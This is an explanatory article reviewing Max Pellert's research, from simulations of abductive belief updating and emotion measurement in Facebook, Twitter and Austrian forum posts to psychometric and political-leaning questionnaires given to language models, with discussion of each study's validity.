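# Max Pellert's research, from emotion on social media to psychological tests of language models

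## Pellert's training and posts, and the ideas behind his work

Max Pellert is a cognitive scientist and computational social scientist who leads a research group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Computational social science is the study of social behaviour with large digital datasets, simulation and automated text analysis. Most readers know him for leading *AI Psychometrics* (2024), a paper in which he and four co-authors gave personality, value and moral questionnaires to language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Earlier, as a doctoral student, he measured people's emotions from their online posts. Both lines of work share a difficulty. A computer can always turn text into a number, but finding out what that number measures takes separate work.

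### Education and posts

Pellert took a first degree in economics at the University of Vienna in 2014, according to the short CV in the University of Mannheim's *Max Pellert, Ph.D*. He then switched to cognitive science and finished a joint master's programme in Vienna and Ljubljana with distinction in 2017. In a 2016 conference abstract, he objected to "rational expectations", the assumption in standard economics that people's forecasts of the economy match those of the economist's own model and contain no systematic mistakes. He wanted to study simulations in which many agents forecast by different rules of thumb.

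From 2017 to 2022 Pellert was a doctoral researcher at the Medical University of Vienna and the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute there. He belonged to the group "Emotional Well-Being in the Digital Society", which the computer scientist David Garcia led with money from the Vienna Science and Technology Fund. He called his thesis "Analyzing the digital traces of individual and collective emotional behaviour". Digital traces are the records people leave as a by-product of using technology, such as social media posts.

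He also worked as an assistant researcher at Sony Computer Science Laboratories Rome, on a project about understanding and improving the news ecosystem. His Mannheim CV says the Sony job started in 2021, a year before he finished his doctorate, while his biography at the Complexity Science Hub places it after the PhD. The affiliations on his papers fit the CV a little better. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2021) lists him at both Sony and the Medical University of Vienna, as does the journal version of July 2022. This doesn't settle the matter, since researchers often keep listing an institution after they leave it.

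In 2022 Pellert became assistant professor in Mannheim, at Markus Strohmaier's Chair for Data Science in the Economic and Social Sciences. He was then interim Professor for Social and Behavioural Data Science in Konstanz, where Garcia has held a professorship of the same name since October 2022. Pellert still held the interim post in July 2024, when he gave a talk on AI psychometrics in the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *SORS* seminar series. By 2025 he had moved to the center as a principal investigator. He leads its *AI Psychometrics and Complexity Science* research line, which covers psychological tests of language models, simulated surveys and games between models, along with the older topics of online emotion and polarization.

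By July 2021, Pellert listed Graz University of Technology among his three affiliations in *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021). *Dashboard of Sentiment in Austrian Social Media During COVID-19* (Pellert, Lasser and colleagues, 2020) had given no Graz address for him. The affiliation probably came through Garcia, who was a full professor in Graz from 2020 to 2023 (University of Konstanz, *Prof. David Garcia*). TU Graz's *Team Garcia* page lists Pellert as a member of the lab, but his own biographies include no job there, so the sources establish only that he belonged to Garcia's team.

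### Learning from a coin in a dim room

Pellert's first research, before he studied emotion, was about how an agent should change its beliefs when the evidence is doubtful.

The textbook answer for evidence that is not doubtful is Bayesian updating. Take the probability you gave a hypothesis beforehand, multiply it by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and rescale so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one. This assumes that you know what the evidence is. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey extended the method to cases where you don't. Suppose you glimpse a coin in poor light and are only 80% sure it landed heads. Jeffrey's rule, Jeffrey conditionalization, tells you to work out what you would believe if it were heads, work out what you would believe if it were tails, and average the two with weights of 80% and 20%. With *q* for how sure you are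 of heads, the new probability of a hypothesis *H* is

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = q\,P(H \mid \text{heads}) + (1-q)\,P(H \mid \text{tails})$$

A rival tradition in philosophy starts from inference to the best explanation, the idea that explaining the evidence well is a reason to accept a hypothesis. The philosopher Igor Douven had studied a numerical version that adds a small bonus to Bayesian updating for whichever hypothesis explains the evidence best. Many philosophers dislike any departure from Bayes because it leaves the agent open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Douven replied that the bonus can improve speed and accuracy enough to make up for the risk.

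His version only covered evidence that is certain. In his master's thesis, *Collective dynamics of multi-agent networks*, Pellert added the bonus to Jeffrey's rule, which handles uncertain evidence, and tested the result in simulations of single agents and of agents who influence each other through a network. He and Borut Trpin, a philosopher in Ljubljana, then worked out the single-agent case in a 2018 journal paper, with Trpin as first author.

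Trpin and Pellert, in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, imagine a magician with 11 identical-looking coins. One never lands heads, the next lands heads 10% of the time, and so on up to a coin that always does. The magician picks one and tosses it up to 1,500 times in a dim room. Two simulated agents start by giving every coin the same probability, 1/11, and try to work out which one he picked. One agent uses Jeffrey's rule. The other uses the explanation rule, which replaces *P*(*H* | heads) in the formula above with

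$$\frac{P(H)\,P(\text{heads}\mid H) + f(H)}{\sum_j \left[P(H_j)\,P(\text{heads}\mid H_j) + f(H_j)\right]}$$

and does the same for tails. The bonus *f* is 0.1 for the best explanation and zero for every other coin. To find the best explanation, the agent keeps a tally of which side each toss more probably showed and picks the coin whose bias comes closest. After heads, tails, heads, heads the tally stands at 75% heads, so the 70% coin and the 80% coin split the bonus.

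If both agents are 80% sure that the first toss was heads, the Jeffrey agent raises the probability of the always-heads coin from 0.09 to about 0.15, and the explanation agent raises it to about 0.29.

Trpin and Pellert ran 55,000 simulations, 1,000 for each coin at each of five settings of the light. An agent "called" a coin when its probability for that coin passed 0.95. The last two rows give the error as a Brier score, which is zero when an agent is certain of the right coin and grows as its probabilities move away from the truth.

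| | Explanation rule | Jeffrey's rule |
|---|---|---|
| First call was the right coin | 49% | 16% |
| First call was a wrong coin | 30% | 24% |
| Never called a coin | 20% | 60% |
| Average error after 100 tosses | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Average error after 1,000 tosses | 0.02 | 1.06 |

The explanation rule was faster and, over a long run of tosses, more accurate. The Jeffrey agent never made its first call sooner than the other agent, and the gap was more than 100 tosses in all but 30 of the runs where either agent made a call. The Jeffrey agent's average error was higher than 0.91, the score of an agent that ignored every toss and kept giving each coin a probability of 1/11.

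The reason is easiest to see with the coin that always lands heads, in light that leaves both agents 80% sure each time. After about 15 tosses, the Jeffrey agent already expects heads with a probability of about 0.8. The next glimpse also gives heads a probability of 0.8, so the formula leaves every probability unchanged. The agent stops learning when its probability for the right coin is around 0.3. The bonus keeps raising the other agent's probability for that coin, which reaches 0.9.

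How much this counts against Jeffrey is unclear, because in this set-up the dim light makes the agents less sure but never leads them to the wrong answer. When the coin lands heads, both lean towards heads. The explanation agent's tally is therefore always correct, and a rule that rewards agreement with the tally is in effect using error-free data. In a real dim room, someone who is 80% sure ought to be wrong about one time in five. Trpin and Pellert also acknowledge that they chose a measure of "best explanation" that suits coin tossing. Other measures would have given the bonus to the most lopsided coins after every toss. They took the size of the bonus from Douven and did not systematically test other sizes.

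The rule also leads to hasty judgments early on. In a second set of 500,000 simulations, fair and nearly fair coins were much more common than the rest, and both agents were given this information. The explanation agent's first call was wrong in 47% of runs, against 3% for the Jeffrey agent, although the explanation agent had by far the lower error after 1,000 tosses. Trpin and Pellert conclude that their rule suits someone with plenty of evidence and many chances to change their mind, but is a poor choice for someone who will see only a few tosses. According to an older biography at the Complexity Science Hub, the thesis showed the "superiority" of the explanation approach in coin tossing. That claim is stronger than the paper supports.

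Trpin has continued to work on the question. In *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence*, Dellsén and Trpin (2025) use new simulations to compare several ways of handling doubtful evidence. Pellert moved on to data from real people, which made his estimates harder to check. In the coin simulations, the programmer knows the right answer, but nobody has a record of how a country really felt on a given day.

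### Four terms from his later work

**Sentiment analysis** is the automatic estimation of the emotion expressed in a text. The simpler method is to count words from a list. In *Using Social Media Data to Capture Emotions Before and During COVID-19*, Metzler, Pellert and Garcia (2022) give the example of a 25-word tweet containing "anxiety", which scores 4% because one of its words is on the anxiety list. Researchers can also count the whole tweet as anxious and calculate the share of that day's tweets that are anxious. Anyone can check these counts by hand, but a simple word count still counts "not happy" as containing a happy word.

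The other way is to train a classifier, a program that learns from texts people have already labelled with emotions. With enough tweets like "not happy with this bus company" labelled as angry, it can learn that "not" changes the meaning of what follows. But it's hard to find out why it gave a particular tweet a particular label, so it's hard to spot a mistake it makes repeatedly. Word lists make plenty of mistakes too, but if those mistakes aren't all in the same direction, they tend to cancel out over many thousands of tweets, so this cruder method can still work for a whole population.

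The better classifiers are built on a **language model**, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict or represent language. In one common kind of training, the program hides a word, as in "she took an umbrella because of the ___", and adjusts the network until it gives "rain" a high probability. This requires no human labelling, so the training text can include all of Wikipedia and much more. The network learns a lot about word order and context in the process. Researchers can then turn it into an emotion classifier by training it a little further on a much smaller set of labelled tweets. The models behind chatbots learn to predict the next word instead of a hidden one.

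A **psychometric inventory** is a standard questionnaire whose answers psychologists score together to measure a trait, a value or an attitude. A short one for extraversion might ask people to rate "I enjoy meeting new people" and "I prefer to spend my evenings alone" from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Agreeing with the second item suggests lower extraversion, so the scorer reverses that rating. Someone who answers 5 and 2 gets scores of 5 and 4, which average 4.5. Real inventories use more items because any single answer may reflect an unusual reading of the question.

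**Validity** is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The positive-emotion word list that Metzler and colleagues used includes "yummy", "handsome" and "bonus", so a day on which many people post about dinner could look like a happy day, whatever their mood. Researchers can check for this by comparing the word counts with an independent measure, such as a survey of how people feel, to see whether the two rise and fall together. Metzler and colleagues want a check like this for each particular use, since a list that works on English tweets may fail on an Austrian newspaper forum. Similarly, psychologists may have good evidence that a person's extraversion score on a questionnaire is related to how they behave at parties, but that evidence comes from people and doesn't automatically apply to a language model that fills in the same form.

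## Measuring emotion from online posts and checking it against surveys

### How quickly feelings fade on Facebook

As a doctoral student in Garcia's group, Pellert led a study of how long feelings last. *The individual dynamics of affective expression on social media* (Pellert, Schweighofer and Garcia, 2020) used Facebook status updates from 2009 to 2011 that volunteers had donated to research through the myPersonality app. The researchers dropped people with fewer than 20 updates, and updates with no scorable words, which left 16.9 million updates by 114,967 people.

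They scored each update on valence, which is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated the person is. "Joy" is high on both and "sadness" is low on both. Their main word list rates 13,915 words from 1 to 9, and an update's score is the average rating of the words in it. A second, longer list gave very similar results.

Their model has two parts. Write *x* for either valence or arousal, and μ for the person's baseline, which is the average over all their updates. Posting moves the person towards the baseline at once:

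$$x_{\text{after}} = \mu + k\,(x_{\text{before}} - \mu)$$

Here *k* is the fraction of the deviation that survives the act of posting. What survives then fades exponentially, so that after Δ*t* seconds the expected value is

$$E[x(t+\Delta t)] = \mu + e^{-\gamma \Delta t}\,(x_{\text{after}} - \mu)$$

For valence, the best fit was *k* = 0.38 with a decay rate γ of 0.0070 per second. For arousal, *k* was 0.45 and γ was 0.0105 per second. The average baseline was slightly pleasant (valence 5.88) and fairly calm (arousal 4.13).

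If someone with a baseline valence of 5.9 writes an update while feeling 2 points above that baseline, posting it cuts the gap to 0.76 points. The gap then halves every 99 seconds (ln 2 divided by 0.0070), falling to 0.09 points after five minutes. For arousal, the gap from baseline halves every 66 seconds.

People can stay angry for longer than five minutes, and the model allows for this by treating new events that renew the anger as outside noise. Pellert and his coauthors fitted the model to every pair of consecutive updates, however far apart. But the valence of consecutive updates was detectably correlated only when they were less than about 141 seconds apart, and two updates that close together may be about the same thing.

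The estimate for posting is less reliable than the one for decay. Word scores are noisy, so an update that scores 2 points above someone's baseline probably overstates the feeling behind it. The next update will tend to score closer to the baseline even if posting has no effect, and the fitted *k* includes that difference. Pellert and his co-authors compared their model with one "without expression effect", but they set *k* to 0 in that model instead of 1, the value that would mean no effect. In their equation, *k* = 0 means that posting removes the feeling completely.

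*The dynamics of emotions in online interaction* (Garcia, Kappas and colleagues, 2016) provides better evidence from an experiment in which people rated their own feelings before and after writing a post. Arousal moved towards neutral after writing. Valence did so only when people were replying to someone else, which they don't do in a Facebook status update.

### Austria in the spring of 2020

Feelings that fade within minutes in one person can last much longer across a population. For their COVID-19 dashboard, Pellert and colleagues collected Austrian posts from Twitter (2.0 million posts), the forum beneath the live news tickers of the newspaper *Der Standard* (1.8 million) and a chat platform for students (158,000). Every morning a program updated the frequency of words for anxiety, anger, sadness and positive emotion. It compared each day with the same weekday in a pre-pandemic period,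 since people write more cheerfully at weekends.

Anxiety words jumped on all three platforms in late February, around the first confirmed Austrian cases, and rose again in the weeks before the lockdown of 16 March. They stayed above the baseline on Twitter from 22 February to 7 April, more than six weeks, and on the *Der Standard* forum for more than four weeks. Anger words fell and stayed low on Twitter from 9 March to 29 May, nearly 12 weeks. For the *Der Standard* forum, the authors describe a four-week fall in anger words, but the dates they give (21 February to 23 April) span about nine weeks.

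It's hard to know how much of this was emotion. One early spike in anxiety coincided with news of a terrorist attack in Hanau, Germany, and it vanished when the authors removed the word "terror" from the list of anxiety words. Another spike, on 27 April, shrank by a third when they excluded tweets with words such as "chancellor" and "scaremongering". Austrians were discussing reports that their government had deliberately stoked fear, which doesn't necessarily mean they were afraid themselves. The fall in anger is also hard to interpret, because the anger list includes words about violence and crime, which people have less occasion to use when they are discussing a virus.

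Pellert also worked on a wider study of the same period, *Collective Emotions during the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Metzler, Rimé and colleagues, 2022). It covered tweets from 18 countries in six languages for five weeks after each country's outbreak began. Anxiety words surged early in every country, and anger words fell as governments tightened their restrictions.

### The objection, and why averaging might answer it

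A series like the dashboard's is an emotion macroscope, a record over time of a whole community's emotions, built from many people's posts. Psychologists have good reason to worry that the posts don't show how anyone feels. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window...*, challenged the use of emotion word counts to measure how individual Facebook users feel. In a similar test on recordings of everyday speech, described by the British Psychological Society, researchers compared 1,579 measurements of people's emotion words with the mood the same people reported around that time, and found no association.

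Comparisons between places are also unreliable. Jaidka and colleagues found in 2020 that, across regions of the United States, the use of positive words correlated only weakly, and sometimes negatively, with how satisfied people said they were.

None of this rules out a macroscope, for two reasons. The first is that random errors cancel out when many posts are averaged. Suppose people's moods vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the score of a post is the writer's mood plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. Across individual posts, score and mood correlate at about 0.2, which is close to useless. But in a daily average of 20,000 posts, each by a different person, the noise and the personal ups and downs together have a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the population's average mood varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average score will follow it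 with a correlation of about 0.98.

The other reason is that people's word habits change little over time. Earlier research had linked "love", "good" and "LOL" to *lower* well-being, and Pellert's group removed these words from its positive list. If people in one region often type "LOL", the region will look happier than it is when compared with other regions. But if they type it about as often this week as last week, the habit doesn't affect whether the region's score rises or falls.

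Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect everyone's posts on the same day, such as the "terror" spike. If the example above included a shared error of 0.2, the correlation would drop to about 0.7, however many posts were collected. So the argument shows only that a macroscope could work.

### Twenty days at a newspaper

From 11 to 30 November 2020, *Der Standard* showed its online readers a one-question survey alongside every article, asking whether they had a positive or a negative feeling when thinking back to yesterday. Readers answered 268,128 times. Pellert and colleagues compared the daily share who chose "good" or "somewhat good" with the emotion expressed in the newspaper's own forum. To measure emotion in the posts, they subtracted negative from positive emotion and averaged two methods, a German word list and a ready-made classifier. They report the number of forum posts as both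 452,013 and 635,185. The second figure matches one of their tweet counts, so the first is probably right.

The correlation between the forum and survey measures was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.97), where 1 would be perfect agreement. Day-to-day changes in the forum measure also accounted for 70% of the variation in day-to-day changes in the survey.

They then repeated the analysis on 515,187 Austrian tweets. They had preregistered this part, publicly recording their hypothesis and method in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever method worked. The correlation was 0.63 (0.26 to 0.84). It rose to 0.71 when they included accounts with up to 100,000 followers instead of 5,000, and to 0.90 when they also assumed that Twitter lagged the survey by a day. They suggest the lag occurs because news takes longer to reach Twitter's wider audience. That may be true, but they chose the lag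 after seeing the data, so 0.63 is the fairer figure.

The text methods gave uneven results. Negative words in the forum had almost no correlation with mood (0.03), while on Twitter the correlation was −0.63 with the same word list and no lag. The researchers suspect dialect is the reason, because forum users write more Austrian German, perhaps especially when they swear or complain, and the list contains only standard spellings.

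Twenty days is a short time, and it is shorter than it looks. To allow for people who answered around midnight, the authors averaged the text over three-day windows, so each day's value shares two thirds of its data with the next. There are only about seven windows that don't overlap. They had no later survey to test against, but they did check whether the forum and Twitter kept moving together over a longer period, and found a correlation of 0.53 from mid-September to the end of December 2020. (They print the final year as 2021. The preprint with the same result came out in August 2021, so this must be a slip.)

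A strength of the survey is that it included readers who never post, because this suggests that the people who write in a forum can reflect the mood of those who only read it. They may not reflect the mood of Austria as a whole. In the preprint's supplement, Pellert and colleagues show that men, young adults and people with higher education are over-represented on both Twitter and the *Der Standard* forum. In a representative survey, about 18% of Austrians said they had a Twitter account and 7% said they had one at *Der Standard*. Emotion measured on the two platforms may match only because similar people use both.

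### Two years of British tweets

Every week, the polling company YouGov asks about 2,000 people in Britain which emotions they have felt, choosing them to match the population so that their answers can represent the whole country. Garcia and colleagues compared two years of these answers, up to June 2021, with 1.5 billion British tweets. Garcia led the study, and Pellert developed the text methods and ran the data analysis.

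They preregistered their hypotheses on 30 October 2020 and treated everything after October as a prediction. To correct for gender, they calculated each emotion separately for men and women and weighted the two equally, because men had written 64% of the tweets whose author's gender was known.

| Emotion in the survey | Text method | Correlation up to October 2020 | Correlation from November 2020 |
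|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Word list | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | Classifier | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | Word list | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | Classifier | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | Word list | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Happy | Classifier | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The measurement clearly succeeded for sadness. For happiness, the word list failed, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis. The classifier did much better, but the researchers built it after registering the study, so its results are a reanalysis rather than a preregistered test.

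The results for fear are the hardest to interpret. The high early correlations include the large spike at the start of the pandemic, when almost any measure of fear would have gone up. In the calmer period afterwards, the correlations were much lower and depended on the gender correction. Without it, they fell to 0.26 for the word list and 0.02 for the classifier.

Garcia and his co-authors point out that surveys don't agree perfectly with each other either. Weekly polls before the 2020 US election correlated with each other at 0.66 for support for Joe Biden and 0.53 for Donald Trump. I wouldn't give this comparison too much weight, because voting intentions barely moved that year, so the changes within each poll would mostly be noise.

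It is still surprising that Twitter users, who are not a cross-section of Britain, should track the country's mood at all. One explanation the authors offer is "social sensing": people also tweet about how others around them feel, so their tweets cover more of the population than the users themselves. In support, they found that tweets with anxiety words were 75% more likely than other tweets to contain a pronoun such as "she" or "they". For sadness words the figure was 62%, and for positive words 35%. (Their main text swaps the first two figures, and their table has them this way round.)

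Tweet length weakens this evidence. Longer tweets are more likely to contain both emotion words and pronouns, whatever people are writing about. When the researchers counted mentions of named people instead, the difference for anxiety was only 3%. The results for explicit statements give a better hint. Tweets like "I am sad" correlated with sadness in the survey at only 0.24 over the two years, well below the figures for sadness words in general. But such statements are also much rarer, so their weekly counts are noisier.

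Neither the Austrian nor the British study can show that a particular post reveals what its writer felt, because neither links posts to the survey answers of the same people. The Facebook model needs evidence closer to this, since it follows individuals from one update to the next. The two studies also don't establish that one region is happier than another, or that the methods will keep working as a platform's users and their language change. Pellert later helped test language models fine-tuned on British tweets as another way to measure the national mood.

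### Robots, AI and a divided forum

Pellert has also contributed text analysis to research led by the Finnish social psychologist Nina Savela on how people write about technology. In *Emotional reactions to robot colleagues in a role-playing experiment* (2021), Savela, Oksanen and colleagues had people in the United States imagine working alongside robots and write a short post about it. Participants wrote less enthusiastically about robot teammates than about human ones. Because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, they avoided a problem with ordinary social media data, where people who choose to post about robots may already have strong feelings about them.

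In *Affective, cognitive, and contextual cues in Reddit posts on artificial intelligence*, Savela, Pellert and colleagues (2025) analysed 455,634 Reddit posts about AI from 2005 to 2018. They found that the language was more analytical than emotional, and that other users were more likely to engage with the analytical posts. The data end four years before ChatGPT, so they don't show how people write about AI now that it is in everyday use.

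In *Unpacking polarization*, Fraxanet, Pellert and colleagues (2024) studied political division using votes, which avoids the difficulty of reading emotion from words. Users of the *Der Standard* forum can vote each other's posts up or down, and since 2013 the site has shown who cast each vote. The researchers treated these votes as a network of friendly and hostile links between users. They did the same for Birdwatch, a fact-checking community on Twitter in the United States. Both communities split into two large groups along political lines.

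The method separates antagonism from alignment, which people usually lump together as polarization. Antagonism is how hostile a debate is, and alignment is how closely the hostility follows the main divide between the groups. For example, two debates in which 40% of the votes are negative are equally antagonistic. But if nearly all the negative votes in the first go from one camp to the other, while people in the second vote down members of their own camp just as often, only the first deepens the existing split. In the Austrian forum, COVID-19 was closer to the second kind of debate, because it set users against each other without strictly following the usual political divide.

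## Giving psychological questionnaires to language models

### From measuring text to testing models

Pellert first used deep learning to measure emotion in other people's writing with the classifier in his 2022 newspaper study. He had also worked on simpler alternatives. In *Colexification Networks Encode Affective Meaning*, Di Natale, Pellert and Garcia (2021) estimated emotional ratings for words missing from a list by looking at which concepts share a word in other languages. The method did about as well as machine learning trained on a large body of text.

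In Mannheim he began to study language models themselves. Markus Strohmaier's research group there worked with psychologists who specialised in questionnaires. Beatrice Rammstedt held the university's chair in psychological assessment and survey design, and had co-written the German version of a Big Five personality questionnaire. Clemens Lechner worked at GESIS, a social science research institute. Both co-wrote *AI Psychometrics* with Pellert, Strohmaier and the computational social scientist Claudia Wagner. In 2023 Pellert also published an essay, "KI – nicht ohne Eigenschaften" ("AI, not without qualities"), apparently a play on the title of Robert Musil's novel *The Man Without Qualities*.

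In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) assume that a language model picks up psychological traits, "metaphorically speaking", from its training text. Countless people wrote that text, and it carries traces of their personalities, values and prejudices. If an employer uses the model to sort job applications, those traces could affect who gets an interview. Pellert and colleagues argue that personality questionnaires could reveal such traits because they consist of sentences, which language models process.

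Researchers had been giving psychological tests to computers since the 1960s, but mostly tests of ability. Thomas Evans, for example, wrote a program that solved geometric analogy puzzles from an intelligence test. Unlike those puzzles, a questionnaire item such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" has no right answer, so a language model's score is only useful if it reflects some real tendency in the model.

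### How a model fills in a form

Researchers can get a language model to answer a questionnaire item by hiding a word in the item and seeing what the model fills in, or by having the model write a reply, as a chatbot would. Pellert and colleagues consider both methods workable, but they chose zero-shot classification, in which a model picks among labels it wasn't trained to use. They used a version based on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. For example, "A man is playing the guitar on stage" entails "a man is making music", but not "the man is famous". Developers train a model on many labelled pairs like these. The researchers then present a questionnaire item with each possible answer, from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", and record the probability of entailment for each.

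This avoids two problems with models that write text. Their replies can vary between runs and can change with the order of the examples in a prompt. The authors left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT partly for these reasons. They also lacked full access to these models, and a company can filter or change a model's output without telling anyone. With freely available models, other researchers can repeat the analysis on the same versions without paying.

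The drawback is that the paper doesn't cover the chatbots most people were using when it came out. Its six English-language models include RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BART, which build on the 2018 model BERT. None of the six is a chatbot, and all are small and dated next to today's assistants.

Here is how an item can become a score, using invented probabilities. Suppose the item is "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and the five answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, get probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.30. Weighting each answer's value by its probability gives

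$$1(0.05) + 2(0.10) + 3(0.15) + 4(0.40) + 5(0.30) = 3.8$$

If the reverse-scored item "is reserved" scores 2.9, it counts as 3.1 (6 minus 2.9), and averaging it with the other item's 3.8 gives 3.45 for extraversion. Pellert and colleagues say they combined the probabilities by each questionnaire's standard scoring rules. Weighting by probability is the simplest way to do that, and other choices would change the result. For example, using only the most probable answer would turn the 3.8 into a 4.

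With weighted averages, a model that gives all five answers the same probability scores exactly 3 on every trait. These scores suggest a very moderate character even though the questionnaire has measured nothing.

Entailment may also not amount to self-description. A person who ticks "agree" is reporting on themselves, whereas the model only scores how well two pieces of text fit together, a skill it acquired from extra training on sentence pairs. Some of the profile may come from those pairs instead of the broader body of human writing that interests the authors.

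### Balanced personalities and conservative morals

On the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the English-language models had similar scores. All scored fairly high on agreeableness and extraversion and low on neuroticism, which the authors describe as a balanced and well-adapted profile. Scores differed more on the German version. The same multilingual model could also score differently in the two languages. XLM-RoBERTa, for example, scored higher on agreeableness in English than in German. The authors suggest that the translation of the items or differences in the training text could explain this.

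They also used a 28-item questionnaire on four "dark" traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Most models scored between 2 and 3 out of 5, although DistilRoBERTa and BART scored high on narcissism. They considered this unremarkable because human scores also cluster around the middle of the scale, but a model with no leanings could score there too.

The models put more weight than politically moderate Americans on the moral norms of authority, loyalty to the group and purity, which conservatives usually stress. On a questionnaire about gender, all the models leaned towards the view that people of the same sex or gender are alike. They also tended to disagree with statements such as "Nonbinary gender identities are valid".

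Newer assistants seem to have different moral profiles. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave questionnaires to nine recent models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The models generally rated fairness and avoiding harm above authority, loyalty and purity. This is compatible with the finding of Pellert and colleagues, who compared models with people rather than one moral concern with another. A model could rate fairness above authority and still rate authority higher than most Americans do.

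Pellert and colleagues used the questionnaire on values to test for gender bias. Each of its 57 items describes someone, as in "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her", and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. The questionnaire has a version with male pronouns and a version with female pronouns that are otherwise identical, so any difference between a model's scores on the two must come from the pronouns. Pellert and colleagues write that the differences "mostly appear small". The largest was for DeBERTa, which scored noticeably higher on achievement in the male version.

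### What Pellert told the public

The University of Mannheim's press release, *Study Shows that Language-Based AI Models Have Hidden Morals and Values* (2024), made a stronger claim. It said that some models reproduce gender prejudices, emphasising achievement when the person is male, and security and tradition when the person is female. It did not mention that most of the differences were small. The paper's discussion of the results highlights only the difference in achievement.

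Pellert was also more confident in the press release than in the paper. In the release, he said the study shows that psychometric tests used successfully on people for decades "can be transferred to AI models". In the paper, he and his co-authors call for continued work on whether the tests are valid for models and admit that several of their own assumptions are "so far untested".

The harms he describes are social. Employers increasingly use language models to assess job applicants, and a prejudiced model could treat some applicants unfairly. He wants researchers to start monitoring models now, because the prejudices could be entrenched in five or ten years. He and his co-authors argue for monitoring models throughout their lifetime. This requires unrestricted access to "frozen" copies, because otherwise researchers can't tell which version they are testing.

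Pellert and his coauthors also warn against treating language models as people. They call the models "mere prediction machines" whose traits rest on language alone and are much narrower than those of a human mind. But they don't think this makes the traits harmless. They suggest that if the tests turn out to be valid, developers might deliberately change a model's traits to reduce bias.

### Do the scores measure the traits they are named after?

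In their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) cite *AI Psychometrics* among the papers that developed new ways of measuring such traits. They also write that merely giving a model a scale and reporting the score has limited scientific value. Researchers need to check whether the scale still works for a model.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), one of the first thorough checks, found that models often agreed with contradictory statements, such as that they are extraverted and that they are introverted. The researchers gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and compared the answers with those of about a million people. To measure the tendency to agree, they reversed the scores of the opposite items, as in the example above, and subtracted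 their average from the average of the ordinary items. A consistent respondent gets about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything gets 4. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 got 0.6, and the other two models got about 1.5. GPT-4's score is high but within the human range, since 11% of people scored higher.

They then had each model answer a newer questionnaire in the role of 100 different characters. People's answers to this questionnaire fall into five groups of related items, one for each trait, but the models' answers did not. Yet the usual measure of how closely answers to a scale's items agree was 0.90 or higher for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people, so a researcher who looked only at that measure would have thought the test worked well.

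None of this tests the models in Pellert's paper. Sühr and colleagues suspect that the tendency to agree comes from training on human ratings, because raters may prefer models that agree with them. Pellert's older models had no such training. Pellert and colleagues did make a limited check, and judging from the example items, strong agreement and strong disagreement were not both likely for the same item. But they checked each item separately, and the contradictions in the later study only appear when you compare an item with its opposite. Six models are also far too few to test whether the answers fall into five groups.

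In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. They found that a single dimension, spanning measures of empathy, mindfulness, personality and much else, accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores. It seems to reflect partly how readily a model endorses statements about having feelings and a body, and partly how much it gives socially desirable answers. A model that scores higher than another on empathy may therefore just be more willing to say it has feelings.

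However, Shao and colleagues gave each questionnaire five times in both English and Chinese and found the answers consistent enough to identify which model had produced them. This supports Pellert's case for monitoring, because if a model's profile suddenly changes after an update, something in the model has changed, even if "agreeableness" is the wrong name for it.

Shao and colleagues also counted the items without a valid answer, which made up 13.32% overall and 37.81% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Missing answers were especially common for extraversion and emotional stability. Zero-shot classification would hide this problem because it produces a probability for every answer, even when the question makes no sense for a machine.

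### Asking about politics in 30 ways

Pellert later co-wrote *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which measures the political leanings of 11 models with a test designed to account for several of these concerns. Mats Faulborn led the study, and Pellert was the third of five authors.

The researchers took 89 statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire with little scientific documentation. For each statement, GPT-4 wrote a reworded version and a politically opposite one. The researchers combined the original and these two versions with ten ways of asking, such as "Give your opinion on the provided statement", which made 30 prompts per statement. They ran each prompt three times on every model and collected 88,110 responses.

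To score a model, they took the share of left-wing statements it agreed with, minus the share it disagreed with, and did the same for right-wing statements. The final score is

$$\frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

which runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with everything gets the same result on both sides and ends up at 0, so a habit of agreeing can't pass for a political opinion.

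No model was clearly on the right. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, were generally to the left of the base models they came from. GPT-4 was close to the centre, and GPT-3.5 was well to the left, especially on the Political Compass Test.

The scores were often unstable. One base version of Llama 2 scored as moderately left-wing when the researchers asked for its opinion, and as strongly right-wing when they wrote "Please respond to the provided statement". A study that used only one of these prompts could have reported either result, depending on which it chose. Most instruction-tuned models were steadier, with GPT-3.5 the main exception. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5, as many earlier studies had done, shifted the scores far more than other changes of wording.

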